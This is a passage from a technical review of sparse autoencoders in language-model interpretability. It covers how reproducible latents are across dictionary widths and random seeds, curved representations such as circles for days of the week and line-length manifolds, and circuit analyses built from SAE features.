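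## Comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes and training runs

If the latents of an SAE were the model's own units, a second SAE trained on the same activations should learn the same ones. Researchers can test this without knowing the model's features by training pairs of SAEs that differ only in width, or only in their random initial weights, and counting how many latents appear in both.

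A latent that appears in two SAEs may still be wrong, because SAEs with the same training objective can make the same mistake, such as absorbing "starts with S" into "short". If the model has many more features than a dictionary has latents, two SAEs could also each find a different set of correct features, so a latent that appears in only one of them isn't necessarily wrong.

### Matching latents

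The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers pair latents from different dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their decoder columns. They usually count a pair as a match if the similarity is at least 0.7, which is far above chance. For a given direction in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.15. But the threshold is still loose, since even the parent and child latents in the earlier absorption example would meet it.

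The simplest rule pairs each latent with its nearest neighbor in the other dictionary, so several latents can end up with the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Both have B1 as their nearest neighbor, but the algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because that totals 1.65 and the other one-to-one pairing totals 1.0. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found essentially the same share of matches with both rules, so the choice matters little in practice.

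### Transplants between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) set out three properties that a set of latents would need to be the right, or "canonical", units. The set must be unique (no other version of it exists), complete (it includes every necessary feature) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity mainly on eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304.

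To test whether the smaller dictionary was complete, researchers transplanted latents into it from a larger one (768 and 1,536 latents), without retraining either. Adding a latent that had no close match in the smaller dictionary (a similarity below 0.7) usually lowered the reconstruction error. Adding one that did have a close match usually raised the error, because the SAE then added much the same thing twice. In the larger dictionary, 657 latents had no close match, and transplanting all of them cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's, so these latents account for roughly half of the improvement.

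One latent in the larger SAE fires on the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the smaller SAE have a similarity to it of only about 0.3, and the smaller SAE's mean squared error is higher on text where this latent fires (3.29) than elsewhere (2.70).

Nobody would expect a dictionary with only as many latents as the activation has dimensions to be complete. But Leask and colleagues also found new latents at each doubling of the width up to 12,288, and when they compared Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. (For Gemma, transplants usually helped only below a similarity of 0.4, so a cutoff that works for one model may not suit another.)

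### Meta-SAEs

Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in a smaller one, suggesting that they combined them. Training for sparsity can favor such combinations. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each color and shape, represents a blue square with two active latents, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each colored shape, uses only one.

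To look for latents that combine simpler features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder columns of one of their dictionaries. The meta-SAE has 2,304 directions, uses about four of them to reconstruct each column, and explains 55% of the columns' variance. It split the "Albert Einstein" latent into parts that include scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. It split the latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time.

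The 55% figure is much too high to be a coincidence, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random column in 768 dimensions. The decoder columns therefore share a lot of structure, but the latents aren't necessarily composite. A model may place related features in similar directions, with Einstein near other physicists. The Einstein latent would then match a single feature of the model, and a meta-SAE could still compress its column by using the part that physicists have in common.

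If the Einstein direction were only "scientist" plus "German" plus "famous", it would fit Max Planck just as well, and the model would need other information to distinguish the two men. That information could be in the 45% that the meta-SAE leaves unexplained.

Leask and colleagues have further evidence that larger dictionaries contain combinations. The meta-SAE's directions resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, and replacing them with the nearest of those latents made the meta-SAE's reconstructions only slightly worse. But a small SAE's latent for scientists would also help compress the directions for many individual scientists, whether or not the model uses it to represent Einstein. A researcher could test this by changing only the part of the Einstein direction shared with other scientists, then only the rest, to see whether the model ever uses the two parts separately.

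### Different random seeds

Studies seem to conflict on whether separate training runs produce the same SAE latents. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a match. Braun and colleagues had also reported that their training runs were robust to the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose found far less agreement. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the output of an MLP sublayer in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents, and SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B shared 30%.

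Paulo and Belrose used a stricter standard. They ran the Hungarian algorithm separately on the encoder directions and the decoder columns, and counted a latent as shared only if both runs matched it to the same latent in the other SAE with a similarity of at least 0.7. But their SAEs were trained on the same text in the same order, which should make agreement more likely.

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, which helps show whether the two dictionaries are simply different samples from a long list of real features. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each of the other eight SAEs, only about 1% would have no match in any of them. The actual share was about 35%, so some latents reappear in most runs while others hardly ever do.

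A latent without a match can still be easy to describe. One such latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. The algorithm paired it with a latent in the other SAE that had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. A good description is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same latent.

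Agreement fell as the SAEs got wider or had more active latents, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the design used in the earlier reports of more than 90% agreement. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a universal list of what the model uses. In an earlier version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025) also wrote that SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger.

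### Unstable latents and shared subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how reproducible each individual latent is. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a match. They call a latent stable if the share is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. They also compared several designs, all with 16,384 latents:

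| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 50% | 11.8% |

The choice of design therefore explains some of the gap between 94% and 42%. Agreement is a poor goal by itself. In the table, the most reproducible SAE has the lowest explained variance, and TopK SAEs agree more when they have fewer active latents. But *Sparse but Wrong* showed that too few active latents can make an SAE mix features together, and several SAEs could all learn the same mixtures.

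Unstable latents matter less to the model than stable ones. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but switching off the unstable ones still degraded the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. The unstable latents mostly respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

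Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that an unstable latent is often one of many possible ways to divide up a region that every SAE finds. They tested the idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run. The learned latents for the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, though different runs covered similar regions. Many sets of directions can cover a plane about equally well, so the starting weights decide which set the SAE learns. (A feature that follows a curve leaves an SAE a similar freedom.)

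In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents occupy about 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable latents. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents account for another run's almost as well. But two dictionaries can share a region this large and still contain very different latents. The team acknowledges that this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

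In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single training run which latents would reappear in others. They found that crowded latents, those with a high average cosine similarity to their ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary, were more likely to reappear. They had expected the opposite. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that unstable latents are different ways of dividing up a small region, because such latents should be crowded.

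In pairs of one stable and one unstable latent from Pythia-70M, crowding correctly identified the stable latent 82% of the time. Firing frequency did so only 61% of the time, and a combination of six measurements did so 87% of the time. Crowding was also the best single predictor in GPT-2 small, the model that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, but with a lower accuracy of 70%.

In a crowded region, a latent might pass the 0.7 cutoff by matching the wrong neighbor. Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents fire on the same tokens. They usually did, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation. So the matches are real, and unstable latents tend to be isolated. This isolation could still fit a region with hundreds of dimensions, where latents have room to be far apart, but the plane is a misleading picture of such a region.

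### Reconstruction settles before the directions

Some of the disagreement between runs comes from stopping training too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the TopK dictionaries kept getting more similar for more than 1,000 passes. The average similarity between a latent and its nearest counterpart leveled off at 0.73. Random dictionaries would have scored about 0.30 in this 128-dimensional space, so 0.73 overstates how well the dictionaries agree.

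*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports an extreme case in which reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the value for random ones. This is less surprising given that the JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance when most of its columns were still close to their random starting values. An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well before it has found any particular directions.

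The same pattern appears in a larger model. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 25 million tokens, loss recovered was very close to the reference SAE's. But only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. A researcher who stops training when reconstruction seems to have converged may be studying latents that more training would replace. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that papers should always report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction.

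Longer training doesn't remove all the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents leveled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents was still rising, though more and more slowly.

The encoder may cause some of the remaining disagreement between training runs. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a search for the best latent values for each activation, which takes more computation. In 16 tests on artificial data, this method recovered the true features almost perfectly, including in settings where ordinary SAEs failed. On four vision and language models, its dictionaries agreed across runs 17.6% more than the average of six SAE designs.

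Choi and colleagues also used the artificial data to check whether agreement is a good sign of correctness. Across methods and settings, similarity between runs correlated at 0.90 with similarity to the true directions. This is encouraging, but the artificial features occurred independently of each other. Training on such data does little to make an SAE absorb or merge features, so the experiment leaves out the errors that separate runs are most likely to share.

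### The atomic-features theory

In October 2026, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* made the best case so far that SAEs can find a model's own units. It starts from the assumption that every activation is an exact sum of a few "atoms":

f(x) = Az(x)

The columns of A are the directions of M atoms, and z(x) lists how strongly each is present in the text x. At most K entries of z(x) are positive, and the rest are zero. The theory also assumes that no combination of up to 2K atoms nearly cancels out. This rules out cases like the earlier activation (1, 1), which two different sets of latents could reconstruct exactly.

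According to the first theorem, if the atoms occur in enough different combinations and strengths, they are in effect the only efficient dictionary. Any other dictionary that reproduces every activation with fewer latents must sometimes use at least twice as many at once. The paper compares this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day could coin one word for both, but would then need a clumsy phrase to describe a tree on its own.

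Real SAEs have too few latents for an exact reconstruction, so the second theorem matters more. It covers dictionaries of width m that use the right number of active latents and have a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. Let pᵢ be how often atom i occurs, and let T(m) be the sum of these frequencies over all atoms except the m most common. The dictionary is then certain to contain a close match for every atom with

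pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the width. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms qualify, starting with the most common. On this account, larger SAEs keep what smaller ones found and add rarer atoms to it.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the theorem covers the first √(m/C) atoms. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, that is only about 360 atoms if C is 1, and fewer if C is larger. SAEs in the paper's simulations recovered a much larger proportion.

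A third theorem extends the result to parents and children. This seems to contradict the derivation of absorption, but the two make different assumptions. In the absorbing dictionary, the parent's latent has to equal the parent's strength minus δ times the child's strength. If both strengths are always 1, this is never negative. The new theorem assumes that a child can be stronger than its parent, so the latent would sometimes need a negative value. Latents can't be negative, so absorption no longer gives an exact reconstruction. It's unclear which assumption is closer to the truth for language models, but absorption is common enough in Gemma to suggest that the new theorem's assumption doesn't always hold.

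### Tests of the theory

The researchers tested three predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The SAEs ranged in width from 512 to 131,072, and the number of active latents rose from 32 to 128 as width increased.

- **Latents should persist as SAEs get larger.** Among the latents of the 4,096-latent SAEs, 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in every one of the five larger dictionaries.
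- **SAEs trained on different texts should share latents.** Across five training sets, pairs of SAEs shared 26–59% of their latents. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, gave at most 15%.
- **Large SAEs should recover both parents and children.** The researchers used word prefixes, places and species as known hierarchies. At every level (both continents and countries, for example), the best latents were on average most accurate at a width of 65,536 or 131,072.

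All three results suggest that larger SAEs still have broad latents alongside narrower ones. The largest Gemini dictionary has latents for food, potatoes and hash browns, and the broader ones usually fire when the narrower ones do. Common latents were also more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts, though this link was weaker in the smallest SAEs.

The results are weaker evidence that the atoms exist. Any method that gains most from common patterns might keep rediscovering those patterns, even if the model doesn't build its activations out of atoms. Principal component analysis is also an easy baseline to beat, because its directions must be perpendicular and so depend heavily on the data. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable share collapsed, although automated descriptions could still get high scores. So at least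 in GPT-2, stability depends on something the model learned and not just on patterns in the text.

The theory also offers another interpretation of the meta-SAE. According to the paper, a latent in a small or overly sparse dictionary is often a "molecule", a mixture of several atoms. For example, one latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE responds to the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest SAE has a separate latent for each. Leask and colleagues instead described latents in the larger dictionary as made up of latents from a smaller one.

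The difference in sparsity between the two sets of SAEs helps reconcile these accounts. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44 while the width grew 128-fold. With so few active latents, a wider dictionary can gain by using its extra latents for combinations. The Gemini SAEs had more active latents at larger widths, which reduces this benefit. Consistent with this, the latents for prefixes that start with "a" had a median similarity of 0.14 at a width of 32,768, with 64 active latents, and almost zero at 131,072, with 128. But the paper treats the latents of its largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, so its examples can't show that those latents are indivisible.

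### What separates the studies

The atomic-features paper also repeated the comparison of random seeds on Gemini, and its results are not far from those of Paulo and Belrose:

| Model | Width | Latents with a match in the other run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini embeddings | 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | about 13,800 | 42% |
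| Llama 3.1 8B | about 131,000 | about 39,000 | 30% |

As the Gemini dictionaries get wider, the share of matching latents falls but the number rises. Both descriptions in the literature are therefore correct. Wider SAEs diverge in that a larger part of each dictionary depends on the seed, but they also agree on more latents, as the atomic theory predicts. There is a substantial chance that another run would not find a latent picked at random from a wide dictionary, but a wider SAE still gives a longer list of reproducible latents.

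The matching rules probably account for some of the gap between Gemini and Pythia at a width of 32,768. The Gemini figures are based only on decoder columns, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to agree. The persistence results may also be slightly too high, since a larger dictionary has more candidates, and at a cutoff of 0.7 a latent can match a mixture that merely contains it. But the researchers got similar results when they compared latents by when they fire, with 60% of the 4,096 latents persisting for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. For SAEs trained on different texts, the range was 25–57% after they discarded every latent with more than one possible partner, which is barely different from before.

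The type of model may matter more. An embedding summarizes a whole text so that a computer can compare it with others. The residual stream of a language model also carries details about the current token and signals that later layers use. Unstable latents in GPT-2 mostly respond to details like word fragments and punctuation, which are less useful in an embedding. The Gemini and Nemotron results may therefore be a best case for SAEs. Testing residual streams is the paper's proposed next step.

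A good test would follow the same concepts through dictionaries of increasing width. Suppose half of the latents that fire on at least one token in 10,000 in a residual-stream SAE depend on the seed. If the atomic theory is right, SAEs with far more latents, enough active ones and long training should share nearly all latents this common across seeds, and the seed dependence should move to rarer ones. If about half of the common latents still depended on the seed at every width, the model probably wouldn't have a single set of atoms for SAEs to find. Existing results don't settle this, because the 8% of latents that remained unstable after 10 billion tokens came from dictionaries of a single width, and the largest comparison on a language model, with Llama 3.1 8B, reports only the overall share.

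## Case studies of representations that are curved

Some quantities don't seem to fit the atomic-features theory, which treats each feature as one direction whose strength can vary. In several language models, the activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle. In others, the activations for the number of characters in a line of text follow a curve that twists through several dimensions. A latent can only add more or less of one fixed direction, so an SAE has to combine several latents to represent these shapes.

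### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). An SAE can learn one latent per day, with a decoder column that points at that day. To fire only on its own day, each latent takes the dot product of the activation with its column, subtracts 0.62 and divides by 0.38. The result is 1 on its own day, 0 on the two neighboring days and negative on the rest, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The SAE then reconstructs each day exactly with one active latent, and each latent has one clear meaning.

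However, the latents' values don't show the order of the days. Going from Monday to Tuesday switches one latent off and another on, and so does going from Monday to Friday. The order appears only in the decoder columns, where the cosine similarity is 0.62 between neighboring days and −0.90 between days three apart.

Two coordinates would preserve the order of the days. If a day is at (a, b), the next day is at (0.62a − 0.78b, 0.78a + 0.62b). This rule works for the whole week, whereas one latent per day would require seven rules. An SAE could represent the two coordinates with four latents, one for each end of each axis, since latent activations can't be negative. But every day except Monday would then need two active latents, so training for sparsity favors one latent per day.

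### Circles in trained models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to look for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped latents with similar decoder columns and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they found groups in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay on a circle in order, and in Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months. So a group of latents can preserve a circle that no single latent shows. They found few other interpretable shapes, and it is unclear whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

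"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" tests whether models use their circular representations of days and months by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 day questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 did no better than guessing, although it also has the circular representations.

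They then edited the activation at the word for the day or month, moving its point on the circle to another day or month and setting the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, the plane from the SAE latents worked nearly as well as one fitted with labels.

These edits are good evidence that later layers can read the starting day or month from the plane, but they don't show that the model answers by rotating around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked for the month six months after August, it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the part of the activation that holds the sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer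 "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer an addition problem with 14, or sometimes 114.

The model combines the two numbers at layer 18, but a circle for the resulting month doesn't appear at that position until layers 22–25. The addition instead uses circles for numbers, on which numbers that are 2, 5 or 10 apart share a point. A circle that stores a model's input may therefore be a poor guide to how the model computes with that input.

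### Circles from correlated words

A circle can also appear when every month has its own on-off feature. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress a list of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage into 1,000 numbers. The network gave similar directions to words that tend to occur together, because "December" could then help it reconstruct "Christmas". January occurs more often with December and February than with August, so the 12 month directions formed a circle when plotted in the two dimensions along which they varied most.

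This network doesn't need a variable for the time of year. When Prieto and colleagues gave a network enough dimensions, the month directions became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared. A linear readout could also recover almost perfectly which months were present, which would be impossible if the 12 directions lay in one plane. The circle is only a two-dimensional view of a larger arrangement, and a dictionary with one latent per month would be correct.

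Prieto and colleagues contrast this with a network that learned modular addition, where no pair of numbers occurs together more often than any other, so the network's circle can't come from correlations. Removing the circular coordinates cut the network's accuracy from 100% to 3%, while keeping only those coordinates left it at 94%.

The edits by Engels and colleagues don't show whether the points between the days on a language model's circle mean anything, since the model could read the day from the circle either way. However, Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation toward Sunday and "very late" moves it toward Tuesday, as one would expect if the circle represented continuous time.

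Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most about 6 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step in another direction changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters once Gupta and colleagues removed the shifts from context that all seven days shared.

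So the days of the week may be seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. If so, one latent per day describes them fairly well but leaves out their order.

### Counting characters

Line length takes many more values than the day of the week, so it is a better test of how SAEs handle curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to work out how many characters have appeared since the last line break.

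The researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The curve is a compromise, since giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take too many dimensions, while a single line would either put neighboring counts too close together or need a huge range of values. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so accurate linear prediction doesn't show that a model stores a quantity along a straight line.

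The dictionary came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers. Ten of its latents each cover part of the curve. One fires at about 35–55 characters and another at about 45–65, and two are active at a time for most character counts. Reconstructions from these ten latents alone follow the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

Gurnee and colleagues also checked that the model uses the curve. Deleting the six dimensions did much more harm when the next token was a line break than when it wasn't, and replacing their values with the average values for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. An attention head detects the end of a line by rotating the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head then responds strongly when the line is nearly full.

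A researcher who knows the curve can describe this step as one rotation. With only the latents, the researcher has to list how each count latent interacts with each line-width latent, which would be 100 interactions if there were ten of each. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work a "complexity tax", but they also say the latents made the discovery possible. Their earlier attempt without latents failed because they didn't know which quantities to look for.

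T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar latents in the open models Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with different latents firing most strongly at different positions along a line of text. The space these latents span contains nearly the whole curve. This is a weaker result than reconstructing the curve from the latents' actual values, and T-Tech didn't test whether the models use the curve.

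### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied more generally how SAEs represent such shapes, which they call manifolds. They treat an activation as a sum of points, one from each of the few shapes present. If every shape is a straight ray, this is the usual picture of one direction per feature. They distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent a shape:

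- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the shape, and the same group fires everywhere on it.
- **Shattering.** Each latent fires on its own piece of the shape, with little overlap, like the seven day latents.
- **Dilution.** Several latents fire on each piece, and the groups for different pieces overlap, so the SAE uses many more latents than the shape has dimensions.

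They prove that a dictionary can capture a shape in k dimensions if it contains k columns that span those dimensions, all pairs of columns have cosine similarities below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, and the reconstruction error is small. For a circle, the limit on similarity is one third. The seven latents for the days of the week don't meet this limit, because neighboring latents have a similarity of 0.62.

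The proof replaces the SAE's encoder with a step-by-step search that allows negative latent activations. A real SAE doesn't allow them, so two of its latents can cover less than half of a circle centered on zero, and it needs more latents than the theorem suggests.

Bhalla and colleagues first trained TopK SAEs on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, with four present at a time. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. Unrelated shapes shared latents when there were fewer, and the SAEs diluted the shapes when there were many more.

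They then trained five SAE designs (ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs had about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, and the main analysis used only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. The shapes came from prompts about topics such as colors, temperatures, ages, places, days and years. For each shape, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance, and measured how well the chosen latents reconstructed the shape.

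The reconstruction kept improving well after the group had as many latents as the shape has dimensions. It should have stopped improving at that point if the SAEs had captured the shapes, so Bhalla and colleagues interpret the result as dilution. However, the published curve is an average over shapes and designs, and choosing latents one at a time may miss the smallest group that would work. The result is good evidence that SAEs don't typically capture shapes compactly, but it doesn't show that every shape is diluted.

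Also, some of the pieces may not be mistakes. To represent calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fire on a particular final digit, so every ten years, and others for the decade. Bhalla and colleagues treat these as fragments of one shape. But Feucht and colleagues found that the same model adds numbers using features that repeat every ten, so a latent for the final digit may partly match something the model uses.

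### Finding the latents that belong together

To recover a diluted shape, researchers must identify which latents belong to it. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder columns. This can work for the seven days of the week, because each day's column is similar to the next day's, which links all seven in a chain around the circle. It would fail for a captured circle whose axes are perpendicular.

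Bhalla and colleagues therefore also looked at which latents fire together. They recorded each latent i as sᵢ = 1 when active and −1 when inactive, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

probability of s ∝ exp(sum over pairs of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + sum over latents of hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j after allowing for all the others. If the SAE captures a shape, the latents for that shape fire together and the links between them are positive. If it shatters the shape, the latents exclude one another and the links are negative. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative links. A strong link of either sign therefore suggests that two latents belong to the same shape.

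One test compared the Ising model with four other methods on nine latents, the three best each for colors, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, separated the three groups most clearly. The similarity of decoder columns and the correlation of activation strengths failed to separate them. Nine latents is a small sample, and because the simpler measure also worked, it is uncertain how much the Ising model adds.

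The Ising method, applied to a full BatchTopK dictionary, recovered groups of latents for temperature, colors and political bias without using labels. It also found a new group related to measurement error and imprecision in science. Bhalla and colleagues still consider such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the links between latents less clear.

In the paper's comparison, SAEs of different designs agreed much better on the overall shapes than on individual latents, a result similar to the shared subspaces found in GPT-2. The paper suggests that curved shapes explain why training runs produce different latents, but this is probably only part of the explanation, since many unstable latents respond to details such as punctuation.

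### The cost of covering a curve

The reconstruction error caused by a curve can shrink toward zero as the SAE gets more latents. Suppose a quantity can take any value around a circle and the SAE can activate only one latent at a time. With 7 evenly spaced latents, the average squared error is 6.4% of the activation's squared length, and with 14 it is 1.7%. Each further doubling cuts the error to about a quarter. For a surface, such as colors that vary in both hue and lightness, cutting the error to a quarter takes about four times as many latents instead of twice as many. Curvature alone therefore doesn't explain the floor in the fitted scaling laws. If the SAE can activate two latents at a time, it can reconstruct the whole circle exactly with four latents, one for each direction along the two axes.

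Finer coverage may also make each latent easier to describe while hiding the variable. A latent for "45 to 65 characters into the line" has one meaning and could score well on automated interpretability, but its description doesn't mention the curve or the other nine latents. Even that description can be hard to find. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but could tell them apart only after testing them on text with known line lengths. T-Tech found that automatic descriptions of such latents often failed to mention their link to position.

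Editing one of these latents can mislead too. At a count of 50, the latents for 35–55 and 45–65 are both active. Switching off the first leaves a weaker signal that points toward a higher count, so the model may behave as if the line were longer than it is. A researcher who expected the edit to delete "about 45 characters" could misread the change in the output, even if they labeled the latent correctly and added the reconstruction error back.

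## Circuit analyses built from features

A circuit analysis explains a model's output as a chain of steps. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might go from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". If the steps are latents, the analysis can miss a step because of reconstruction error or misrepresent one because its latent is wrongly labeled.

### Sparse feature circuits

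In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE features for Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs at every layer, and wrote each activation as its reconstruction plus the reconstruction error. This sum is exact, so they could treat both the latents and the errors as parts of the model's computation. A single error node holds everything the latents at one place in the model failed to reconstruct.

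They then looked for the nodes that contribute to a behavior, such as predicting "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers". For each node, they estimated how much the model's preference between the verbs would change if the node took its value from the other sentence. The nodes and connections with the largest effects form the circuit.

To test a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average value and calculated

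faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the preference for the correct verb, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. Across four types of sentence, circuits of fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the preference.

Some of those nodes were error nodes. The errors accounted for only 1–15% of the activations' variance, but removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness a circuit could reach. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less harm, probably because the residual stream carries everything earlier layers have written, while a sublayer's output contains only what that sublayer adds.

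The latents were also necessary. Removing a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with all the error nodes left in place.

Circuits small enough for a person to read may explain much less of a model's behavior than larger ones. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until only 86 nodes remained, few enough to label by hand. Some latents in this circuit detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others detect the end of the clause and help carry the subject's number to the verb. But the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21. If the full model preferred the correct verb by 5 points and the averaged model had no preference, this circuit would prefer it by about 1 point.

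### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model produces a single output on a single prompt. It uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP sublayer's output from its input. An SAE describes the model's state at one layer, while a transcoder's latents can replace the MLP computation that updates that state. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with about 235 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%.

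For each prompt, they build a substitute for the model in three steps:

1. Replace the MLP sublayers with the transcoder's latents.
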